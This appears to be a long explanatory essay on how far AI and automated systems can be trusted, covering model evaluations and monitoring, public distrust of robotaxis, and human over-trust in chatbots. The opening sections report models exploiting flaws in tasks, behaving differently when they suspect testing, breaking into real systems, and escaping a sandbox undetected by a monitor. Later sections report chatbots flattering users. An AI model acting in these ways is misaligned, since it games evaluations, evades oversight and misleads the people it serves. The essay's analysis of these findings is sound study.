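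These results come from a couple of days' work on a single task, and the author calls them very tentative. The same post also reports that Fable 5.2 took far fewer shortcuts than earlier models in tests designed to tempt it, but still exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. A developer who looked only at the tests designed to tempt the model might overestimate how much more honest it had become.

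Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the real people it was targeting were part of the simulation. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model apparently believed that nothing was real. This seems right, since a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones in a test could do the same in deployment.

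Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement could have come from better training or from greater awareness of being evaluated. Better scores on the same tests can't show which, because either cause would produce them.

### More realistic tests

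The most direct reply is to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work. In the earlier example, if a bad model recognised only half of the tests, it would pass each one with probability 0.75. Ten passed tests would then cut the risk from 5% to about 0.3%. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's argument that an agent's behaviour depends on the details of its surroundings gives a separate reason to make tests realistic.

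Realistic tests have revealed behaviour that questions alone would miss, as the work on Mythos 5 shows. But AISI's 96% figure suggests that these tests don't yet look like ordinary work to the newest models. Realistic tests can also be less safe. AISI's exercise was realistic partly because the model had internet access, which also let it affect people outside the test. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. A simulated internet is safer, but models may recognise it more easily.

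### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study a model's internal calculations instead of relying on what it says or does. These calculations might reveal that the model suspected a test even if it didn't mention it. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 shows that developers can now use such methods on their most capable models. However, another AI model scored the findings, and a sign that a model suspects a test does not show how it will behave outside one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young wrote in March 2026 that people did not understand models' internals well enough to evaluate safety rigorously in this way.

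Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that developers usually let outside evaluators question a model and read its answers, but not examine its internals. Evaluators also get little time. In 2025, AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues cite research from that year in which testers with access to a model's internal states got more robust results than those who could only ask questions. They want developers to grant such access when a new model is much more capable than earlier ones, with safeguards to protect trade secrets.

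### Monitoring in use

Monitoring collects evidence from real tasks, so it doesn't require anyone to build a convincing test. Suppose the model that passed ten tests, with a 4.1% probability of being bad, goes on to complete 10,000 real tasks. Suppose also that a bad model would misbehave in one task in 1,000, and that a monitor would catch half of those cases. The monitor would catch a bad model five times on average, and the chance of it never doing so would be only about 0.7%. If it finds nothing, the probability that the model is bad falls to about 0.03%. If the monitor caught only 5% of cases, finding nothing would lower the probability only to 2.5%.

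The answer therefore depends on how much monitors catch. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, wrote that current models still seemed relatively bad at hiding their misbehavior, and that recent incidents had left plenty of evidence in the models' written reasoning and other records. But investigators have to search the right records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case from January 2026, which Anthropic did not find until August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four cases and no others as serious.

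Monitoring also seems to be getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected. One of these properties is that models work through hard problems in writing, which monitors can read. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

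AISI also instructed models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected setup, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested the model without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

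The calculation with 10,000 tasks also assumes that a bad model misbehaves fairly regularly. If it would misbehave only in a rare situation that hasn't yet arisen, the monitor will have had nothing to detect, either in tests or in use. Where a single such act could be catastrophic, people have more reason to limit what the system can do than to rely on its good behavior so far.

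## Why do people distrust systems with good safety records?

With AI models, people worry mostly about failures nobody has seen yet. Driverless taxis are a simpler case, because anyone can count their crashes. On surface streets in the cities where Waymo has driven most, its cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. Most people still say they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless taxi.

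### What the polls asked

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults, "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" Only 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable. Another 16% would be somewhat comfortable, 28% not too comfortable and 43% not at all comfortable.

Pew asked about feelings, but YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) includes a question about facts. In May, YouGov asked 1,112 American citizens whether it is currently safer to ride in a driverless car or in one driven by an average person. Of these, 65% chose the car driven by a person and 7% chose the driverless car. The 65% are almost certainly wrong about Waymo's cars on the streets where those cars have driven most, but some of them may have been thinking of other companies' cars, whose safety is less certain.

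Americans' opinion of self-driving cars has not improved as Waymo's safety record has grown. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) combines seven years of surveys of licensed drivers who knew at least a little about vehicle automation. These drivers became more comfortable over that period with fully automated trains and subways, but less comfortable with robotaxis and privately owned self-driving cars. Gallup similarly found that more Americans said in 2025 than in 2018 that cars operated wholly or mostly by humans were the safest option (Fortune, 2026).

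People in other countries are wary too. In YouGov's November 2026 study, *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars, buses, trains*, Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed surveys from 29 countries that asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. On average, 57% gave a rating of 3 or lower. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in people's attitudes to AI, so attitudes vary far more within countries than between them. Some of the interviews took place in late 2022, when few people anywhere had seen a driverless taxi.

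The results also depend on the wording. When Ipsos (2026) asked people in 31 countries whether they would *feel safe* in a self-driving car, 36% said they would and 36% said they would not.

### The "100 percent safe" poll

If people avoid driverless cars only because they think the cars are dangerous, a guarantee of safety should change their minds. The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a market research group, tested this with 2,081 American consumers in March 2026. Hawkins (2026) described the results for The Verge in *Most people still don’t want anything to do with robotaxis*.

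In one poll, 53% of people said they would not ride in a robotaxi, and another 26% were not currently considering it. When the pollsters told people to assume that the technology was "100 percent safe", 42% still said they would never consider using one, and 22% were not currently considering it. Given a choice between a "100 percent safe" robotaxi and a taxi with a human driver, 12% chose the robotaxi and 56% chose the taxi. When the robotaxi was $5 cheaper, 19% chose it and 48% chose the taxi.

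After promises about safety and price, the share of people who either refused or were not considering a ride fell from 79% to 64%. That is a large change for one sentence in a questionnaire, so Hawkins's conclusion that such promises hardly change people's answers seems a little too strong. Most people, however, did not change their answers.

An earlier poll gives a rough idea of how much the guarantee affected people's choice of taxi. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,002 Americans which taxi they would take if price and convenience were equal, without mentioning safety, and 78% chose the human driver and 9% the driverless car. Among people who picked one or the other, about 10% chose the driverless car in that poll, compared with about 18% in the "100 percent safe" poll. The polls also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

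Many respondents may not have believed the guarantee. Auto Service World's *Consumers cool on autonomous vehicles* reports that in another poll by the same group, more than half described autonomous taxis as dangerous and only 5% considered them safe. People who think a machine is dangerous may find it hard to imagine that it is safe just because a pollster asks them to, and no car is 100% safe. The pollsters could have checked by asking people afterwards how likely they thought a crash was. Only those who answered "impossible" and still refused would have been objecting to something other than danger.

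Others may not have been interested in taxis of any kind. A third or more of the respondents said they don't use taxis, ride-hailing services or robotaxis and don't plan to. They could account for much of the 42% who would never consider a robotaxi. They explain less of the choice between a robotaxi and a taxi with a human driver, because about a third of people chose neither, and more than four in five of the rest wanted the human driver.

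Some objections have nothing to do with crashes. In a May 2026 YouGov poll on the disadvantages of driverless taxis, 59% of people chose technical malfunctions, and just as many chose job losses for human drivers. Nearly half chose the lack of human assistance, and 40% chose confusion over who is liable after an accident. People in Britain fear job losses most, according to *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026). A perfectly safe robotaxi would not reassure someone worried about taxi drivers' jobs, and might worry them more.

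A fairly weak preference of this kind can also decide a single trip. At Waymo's estimated crash rate for human drivers, a car on a five-mile trip has about a 1 in 53,000 chance of being in a crash that injures someone. A passenger who would pay $100,000 to avoid such a crash should therefore pay less than $2 extra for a perfectly safe ride. Help with a suitcase could easily be worth more than that. But a mild preference can't explain why one in three respondents said no amount of money would get them into a robotaxi.

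The poll suggests that many people have objections to robotaxis besides danger, and that telling people a car is safe doesn't necessarily convince them. It therefore doesn't show that most Americans would reject a robotaxi they knew to be safe.

### Seeing a machine make a mistake

Psychologists have several explanations for why people might distrust a system with a good safety record. The best known is algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named in a 2015 paper. In their first experiment, people used application data to predict how well business students had done on their course, and could earn money for accuracy. Some first watched a statistical model make predictions and saw how far off each one was. Everyone then chose whether to bet on the model or on their own judgement. Roughly two thirds of those who had not watched the model chose it, compared with about a quarter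 of those who had.

In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people tended to reject a forecasting model even after seeing it make better predictions than they did. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found what looks like the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. They asked people to estimate a man's weight from a photograph, then let them revise their estimates after seeing some advice. Everyone got the same advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from other people. On average, people moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people.

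These results conflict less than their names suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and most of Dietvorst's participants also preferred the model before seeing it err. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters also relied less on the algorithm than other people did, which made them less accurate.

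Later work has mostly given up on the idea that people are either for or against algorithms in general. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) reviews economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and finds that people rely on AI selectively. They may reject useful systems because they can't see how they work, want to decide for themselves or distrust the institution behind them, but they may also rely too much on bad ones. A 2025 meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues, covering 163 studies and about 82,000 people, suggests that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and when they don't think the task requires treating them as individuals.

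Driving a taxi fits the second condition fairly well, but the YouGov poll shows that most people don't think the first is met. If people doubt the cars because they misjudge what the cars can do, and not because of a fixed dislike of machines, evidence might help correct the mistake.

It can also be sensible to react more strongly to a machine's mistake than to a person's. A drunk driver running a red light reveals very little about other drivers, but if one Waymo passes a stopped school bus, thousands of cars with the same software may do it too. This doesn't justify the reaction of the participants who had already seen that the model was better.

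### Dread, unfamiliarity and bad news

Public judgments of risk differed from accident statistics long before driverless cars. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic compared how different groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. Experts ranked it 20th and motor vehicles first.

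The experts' rankings followed the number of deaths each hazard caused in a year. Other people also considered the kind of hazard, and Slovic found that two groups of characteristics mattered most. A hazard scores high on *dread* if people feel they can't control it, it could kill many people at once, or its risks fall unfairly on some people. It scores high on *unfamiliarity* if it is new, hard to observe or poorly understood.

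Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated an early survey of this kind almost four decades later and found much the same pattern. But the pattern is clearer for averages than for individuals. Lennart Sjöberg argued in 2000 that these characteristics explain only about a fifth of the differences between people's ratings.

Most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains, especially with a staff member on board, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology for buses, trains*. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that most are uncomfortable with self-driving cars, although they tend to expect such cars to become as safe as human-driven ones one day. Passengers can't steer a train or a driverless taxi, so lack of control doesn't explain the difference. Familiarity may explain part of it, since driverless taxis are new and London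 has had trains without drivers on the Docklands Light Railway since 1987. Another reason may be that a train can't turn into oncoming traffic.

Slovic proposed another reason in 1993, that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He gave 103 students a list of 45 imaginary news events about a nuclear power plant near their homes and asked how much each would change their trust in its managers. The bad news had much more effect than the good. The only good news with a large effect was that a board of local people had gained the legal power to shut the plant down.

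Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and also found that bad news outweighed good. This imbalance was clearest among people whose views were in the middle. Those who already had a firm view mostly interpreted the news in line with it. People's prior views may therefore partly explain what looks like a general tendency to give bad news more weight.

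Some of the imbalance is also good reasoning. Suppose a passenger thinks a car fails either once in 1,000 trips or once in 10,000, with equal probability. A failure is ten times as probable if the worse figure is right, so one failure makes that figure ten times as likely as the better one. A trip without a failure is almost equally probable under either figure, so it would take about 2,560 successful trips in a row to cancel out the one failure.

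This reasoning works only if people count the successes, which they rarely hear about. On June 27, 2026, a Waymo car collided with a motorbike in south London. In the newsletter *Odds and Ends of History*, O'Malley (2026) writes that many people online took a photograph of the scene as conclusive proof that such cars are dangerous. One more injury crash would raise the injury-crash rate in Waymo's American record by about 0.5%.

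News of problems is sometimes informative. *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended motorway driving in November 2026 after a spate of incidents. Waymo's good safety record comes from surface streets, so a passenger's nervousness about motorways was consistent with the statistics.

### Drivers who think they are better than average

People who accept that driverless cars are safer than the average driver may still doubt that the cars drive more safely than they do themselves. In a 1981 study by Ola Svenson, 88% of American students and 77% of Swedish ones considered themselves safer drivers than the median member of their group. In 2020, Zell and colleagues combined data from over 950,000 people and found that the tendency to rate oneself above average is strong and widespread.

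Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three studies on driverless cars with 4,566 participants. They concluded that consumers demand an extremely high, perhaps unrealistic, level of safety before they would use a driverless car, because of algorithm aversion and a high opinion of their own driving. Attempts to correct these beliefs had little success, and Shariff and colleagues suggest that advocates of driverless cars may be wrong to emphasize safety so much.

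Most drivers could be right when they say they are safer than average. If ten out of 100 drivers average five crashes each over some period and the other 90 average half a crash each, the mean is 0.95 crashes per driver, and 90 drivers are safer than that. At most half can be safer than the median. But to match Waymo's injury rate, a driver would need a rate less than a fifth of the human average, and far fewer people could be right in claiming that.

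Polls suggest that overconfidence in their own driving plays a fairly small part in people's distrust of driverless cars. When YouGov asked people to compare a driverless car with a car they drove themselves, 72% said their own driving was safer and 8% said the driverless car was. When the comparison was with a car driven by an average person, the figures were 65% and 7%. Most people would therefore think the driverless car more dangerous even if they had no illusions about their own driving. Their own skill also shouldn't matter when they choose between a driverless taxi and one with a human driver, since they wouldn't be driving either.

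### Statistics and labels

Giving people the facts might correct mistaken beliefs about safety. The March poll included a small test of this, because respondents also saw Tesla's robotaxi crash record alongside Waymo's. Afterwards, 87% said they were concerned about the safety of Tesla's robotaxis, and 69% said they were less likely to consider riding in one. The poll didn't measure how many people were already worried, but the responses fit Slovic's claim that bad news has a strong effect. In the same poll, the promise of perfect safety didn't sway most people.

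A company also has a reason to make its own statistics look good. A certification label from an independent body might help, since people who can't judge a safety case can still recognise a label. Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people about labels for trustworthy AI and surveyed 302 more. The labels increased people's trust and their willingness to use AI, particularly where the stakes were high.

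Whether a label's effect on trust counts as a success depends on what the label certifies. If people trust any system with a label, a worthless label will produce over-trust as easily as a good one reduces under-trust. Under Jacovi and colleagues' causal condition, a label gives people warranted trust only if a worse system would have failed to get it. The evidence also comes from survey answers, and people may pay less attention to a label when a car pulls up in the rain.

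### Some control over the system

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested a way to reduce algorithm aversion in a 2018 paper. Participants predicted students' test scores and chose whether to use an imperfect model. When they had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, about a third chose it. When they could adjust each prediction by up to ten percentiles, about three quarters did. In another experiment, people were almost as willing to use the model when they could change its predictions by only two percentiles, so whether people have any control seems to matter more than how much they have.

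People want control over cars as well. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026 for *America meets the self-driving car*. Three quarters wanted to be able to take over manually if something went wrong, and those who had ridden in a driverless car wanted this as much as those who had not. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that drivers increasingly prefer systems that assist them while they stay in charge.

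But a car that people are willing to use is not always safer. A nervous passenger who grabs the wheel may cause the crash they were afraid of, and a driver who is supposed to supervise may stop watching the road. The experiment on test scores suggests offering control where it can do little harm. For example, passengers could change the route or tell the car to pull over, but not steer.

Control can also be collective. Three quarters of Batur and Pendyala's respondents thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport. Similarly, the only good news that impressed Slovic's students was that a local board had the power to close the plant.

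### Riders, non-riders and cities with the service

People who have had more contact with driverless cars are much more favourable to them:

| Question | People with more contact | People with less |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very comfortable riding in one (Bishop) | 40% of riders | 5% of non-riders |
| Comfortable riding alone in one (Batur and Pendyala) | 72% of riders | 21% of non-riders |

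Support for robotaxis is also higher in places where they operate. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* describes a January 2026 survey of more than 3,000 consumers by the group behind the "100 percent safe" poll. In areas where Waymo operates, 52% thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Among parents, 30% in those areas were willing to let their children ride in one, compared with 12% elsewhere.

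People who already like the idea of driverless cars are more likely to ride in one, so greater comfort among riders doesn't prove that the ride changed their minds. Batur and Pendyala's figures show how much this could matter. About 7% of their respondents had ridden in a driverless car. For every 1,000 respondents, that makes 70 riders, of whom about 50 were comfortable and 20 were not. Of the 930 non-riders, about 195 were comfortable and 735 were not.

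If riding has no effect on anyone's opinion, then 245 people were comfortable to begin with, and 50 of them, about 20%, went for a ride. Of the 755 who were uncomfortable, 20 did, just under 3%. So if comfortable people are about eight times as likely to try a driverless car, the whole gap between 72% and 21% would appear without anyone changing their mind. That difference is quite believable, because most people have to go out of their way to ride in one.

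The riders also differ from other people in age and education. Almost 13% of adults aged 25 to 44 had ridden in one of the cars, compared with about 1% of those 65 and over, and people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely to have done so as people with some college education. Younger and more educated people are more comfortable with the cars in general. Researchers can adjust for age and education, but adjusting for how curious or nervous somebody was before the ride is much harder.

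Comparing cities avoids part of this problem, because most residents didn't choose to have robotaxis on their streets. But Waymo chose its cities, and San Franciscans may have been more open to new technology than people in most places before the first car arrived. Having the service doesn't guarantee approval either. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (MyNewsLA, 2026) reports that only 5% of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents surveyed had recently used a driverless taxi, and that most were still sceptical of its safety. A San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, which Mass Transit republished, found more support in San Francisco, where 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% were negative and 39% had mixed feelings.

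Those San Franciscans have seen cars block junctions during a power cut, and many have probably seen one make a mistake. If seeing a machine err were enough to put people off, the service should be least popular in the cities that have it. But residents also see thousands of uneventful trips, an experience Dietvorst's participants may have lacked.

Researchers could get a better answer by asking the same people before and after a ride. Xu and colleagues did this in 2018 with 300 students in China, whose trust in automated cars rose after they rode in one. The students knew they were in a study of the technology, and some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. A stronger design would offer free rides to randomly chosen people, including some who would never have booked one, and compare them with people who got no offer.

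Researchers could measure opinion across a whole city before and after a robotaxi launch, then subtract the change in similar cities with no service. Suppose support rose from 40% to 52% in a city that got robotaxis and from 33% to 34% in one that did not. The launch would then seem to have added 11 points, whereas comparing only the final figures would suggest 18.

Experience may also make people comfortable with robotaxis without persuading them that the cars are safer. J.D. Power found that nearly 60% of riders, and about the same share of non-riders, did not think robotaxis drive better than humans. Riders may have got used to the cars, as people got used to lifts without operators. But someone who trusts a car because their own few trips went safely would probably trust a much more dangerous car too, since most of its trips would also end safely.

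## Why do people over-trust systems that make mistakes?

People can get used to a chatbot, as riders get used to robotaxis, without learning how often it fails. Most of its answers are right, the wrong ones look much like the right ones, and usually nobody points out which are wrong.

Automation bias leads people to follow a computer's wrong advice (errors of commission) and to miss problems it doesn't flag (errors of omission). In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer that alerted them to events and recommended actions, while others had only their instruments. When the computer didn't flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When its recommendation contradicted the instruments, students followed it about 65% of the time.

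Complacency means checking a system too little. In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people supervised an automated engine monitor while doing two other tasks. They caught about a third of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but 82% when its reliability alternated between high and low. People with no other tasks caught nearly all the failures. Complacency may therefore depend less on people's character than on how they divide their attention when they are busy.

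### Less checking as systems improve

If a system is right with probability *r* and people catch a share *c* of its mistakes, the share of outputs that are uncaught mistakes is (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*). With 90% reliability and people catching 80% of mistakes, this is 2%. If reliability rises to 99% but people catch only 10% of mistakes because they now rarely see one, the share falls to 0.9%. Uncaught mistakes fall by only 55%, even though total mistakes fall by 90%. If people had kept catching 80%, the share of uncaught mistakes would have fallen to 0.2%.

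A smaller improvement could leave people worse off. If reliability rose from 90% to 95% and the share of mistakes caught fell from 80% to 50%, uncaught mistakes would rise from 2% to 2.5% of all outputs.

People miss rare things even when their only job is to look for them. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

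Checking less can also be sensible. Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches 80% of mistakes, and an uncaught mistake wastes an hour. At 90% reliability, each check saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes on average, so it is worth doing. At 99%, it saves about half a minute, so it isn't. But if an uncaught mistake wasted ten hours, the check would again save 4.8 minutes. Someone may be right to stop checking a chatbot's restaurant tips because they are nearly always good, but would be over-trusting it if they stopped checking its advice on medicines for the same reason.

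### Following a robot through smoke

Robinette and colleagues gave an early demonstration of over-trust in a physical machine in 2016. A robot led each of 26 volunteers to a meeting room. For half of them, it first went into the wrong room and drove around in circles. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed them towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building instead of the door they had come in by. All 26 followed it, including the 13 who had seen it go into the wrong room.

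The sample was small, but all 13 people followed the robot. That would happen less than 5% of the time if fewer than 79% of such people would normally follow it. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

It is less clear what the volunteers trusted. They knew they were in a university study and may have assumed that the researchers would not let a robot lead them into danger. No comparison group had a sign or a human guide instead, so the experiment can't show whether people deferred to the robot more than they would have deferred to anything else that looked official. In the researchers' earlier studies, which used simulated emergencies, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Simulations may therefore be a poor way to predict how people behave when they can smell smoke.

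### What makes a chatbot's wrong answers convincing

A chatbot can argue for its answer, which a flight computer can't. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with a chatbot persuaded people much more often than a one-line hint giving the same answer. In an experiment where participants learned the right answers as they went along, chatbots persuaded them 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. People tended to rely heavily on chatbots from the start, and relied on them less only after seeing evidence that the chatbots were wrong.

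The questions were very hard, however. A separate group of 90 students averaged 47% on them, slightly worse than guessing between the two options. Someone who can only guess loses little by deferring to an adviser of unknown quality, so people may defer less readily on subjects they understand.

People also tend to trust answers that are long or sound confident. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* reports that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. In an online study of 68 people, *Seeing the reasoning* (2026) varied whether a model's written reasoning was correct and how certain it sounded. Correct reasoning increased trust, as it should, but so did expressions of certainty, which a developer can add just as easily to a wrong answer.

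People also trust chatbots that agree with them. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, flattery was the adviser tactic most associated with success. This is only a correlation, and advisers may have flattered people who were already being persuaded. Cheng and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence, finding that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who got flattering responses about personal conflicts trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained its chatbot to maximise users' ratings could therefore increase their trust while making its advice worse.

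Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answer with little thought. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, they ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one example, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. The researchers secretly controlled whether the AI assistant gave the right answer or the tempting one. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered it by 15 when the assistant was wrong.

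A good record can worsen over-trust if the system then changes. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with the help of an AI assistant. In the last round of one condition, the researchers secretly replaced the assistant with a deceptive one. Accuracy fell to around 20% among people who had not watched the relevant part of the video. They could easily have checked the video, but the assistant had given them no reason to think they needed to.

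### When doctors get wrong advice

Expertise gives some protection against over-trust. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced also did worse with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy fell less, from 82% to 46%.

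The same year, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate without help. Advice from a deliberately biased AI model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without help, although the highlighting often showed that the model was relying on something irrelevant.

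Training doctors to use chatbots doesn't remove over-trust. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors with AI training six written cases and advice from a language model. Half of the doctors got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice had no added errors.

These trials show what happens when advice is wrong, but not how often it is wrong. For example, if correct advice raised a doctor's accuracy by 5 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 30, the doctor would gain overall if more than about 86% of the advice were correct. An AI system could therefore cause automation bias and still help patients on average, if it is accurate enough.

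Not all doctors defer too much to AI systems. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies, 10 of which reported over-reliance or similar biases. Other studies described clinicians who dismissed alerts, or whose trust fell sharply after they saw a system err, even though it was performing within its expected limits.

### Teams that do worse than their best member

Giving a person the final say is a safeguard only if the person can tell when to overrule the system. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Compared with the better of the two, teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. They also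 tended to lose on decisions, such as whether a review is fake, and did better when creating something, such as a piece of writing.

Most of those experiments predate the wide use of chatbots. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) found the same loss with a language model. They had 400 people answer difficult questions from the American law-school admission test, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o, half of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. It would have reached 62% if people had given the right answer whenever either their first answer or the advice was correct. They got less than 40% of the possible benefit because they followed some wrong advice and ignored some correct advice.

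Asking people for a different kind of help may reduce the loss. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looks at 122 hard questions, of which an AI model had answered only 46 correctly. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on those 46 questions and by 5.3 points on the other 76, though the smaller gain could easily be chance. The paper treats this difference as a sign of over-reliance, which seems too strong because people's accuracy did not fall on the questions the model got wrong. The difference did not appear when people solved parts of a problem without seeing the model's answers.

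### Feedback and warnings

Accuracy feedback, which made a big difference in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, has the clearest effect on over-trust, but it doesn't eliminate the problem. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes a third experiment by Shaw and Nave, in which 450 people were paid for right answers and given immediate feedback. They overruled the faulty assistant more often, but the assistant still lowered their accuracy.

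Feedback is also hard to get where people need it most. Somebody who asks a chatbot whether to sue a neighbour may wait years to find out if the advice was good, and if they decide not to sue, they may never find out.

Warnings are much easier to add. Bo and colleagues tested a sentence reminding people to verify the model's advice. They compared it with highlighting words where the model's uncertainty was high, and with giving the reasoning but leaving people to work out the answer. All three could reduce over-reliance, but mostly by making people rely on the model less in general.

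A warning can make people more suspicious of advice without making them any better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose half of the advice is good, and people follow 60% of the good advice and 40% of the bad. They make the right choice 60% of the time. If a warning lowers the rates at which they follow good and bad advice to 45% and 30%, they follow less bad advice but also reject more good advice, and make the right choice only 57.5% of the time.

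Only the plain reminder improved on this. It helped people follow good advice more and bad advice less, but only on the law-school questions, not when they estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. Each person answered just two questions of each type, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message they see every day.

*CRiDiT*, the test bed that estimates a person's trust during use, offers weak evidence that people over-trust systems that make mistakes. When its software estimated that someone was trusting a chatbot too much, it displayed a message asking them to verify the output. The person's estimated trust did not change on 21 of the 26 occasions when this message appeared without any other intervention. A hidden operator also introduced flaws into the chatbot's answers, and estimated trust did not change in 16 of 25 cases.

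But the study had only 15 participants and 144 recorded steps. The operator chose when to intervene instead of assigning warnings at random, so the results can't show what the warnings caused. The gap between trust and trustworthiness narrowed in the six cases where the operator had an answer corrected for someone the software classified as over-trusting. But this was largely built into the calculation, because every correction automatically raised the chatbot's trustworthiness score.

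### Explanations and displays of uncertainty

An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, even though it should help people spot mistakes. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people and found that explanations made them rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

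Showing more of a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily help. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues had 559 people solve ten reasoning problems with AI answers. Those who also saw a summary of the model's reasoning did no better than those who saw only the answers. In an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, family doctors and members of the public judged images of skin. The results suggest that explanations can sometimes do more harm than good, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

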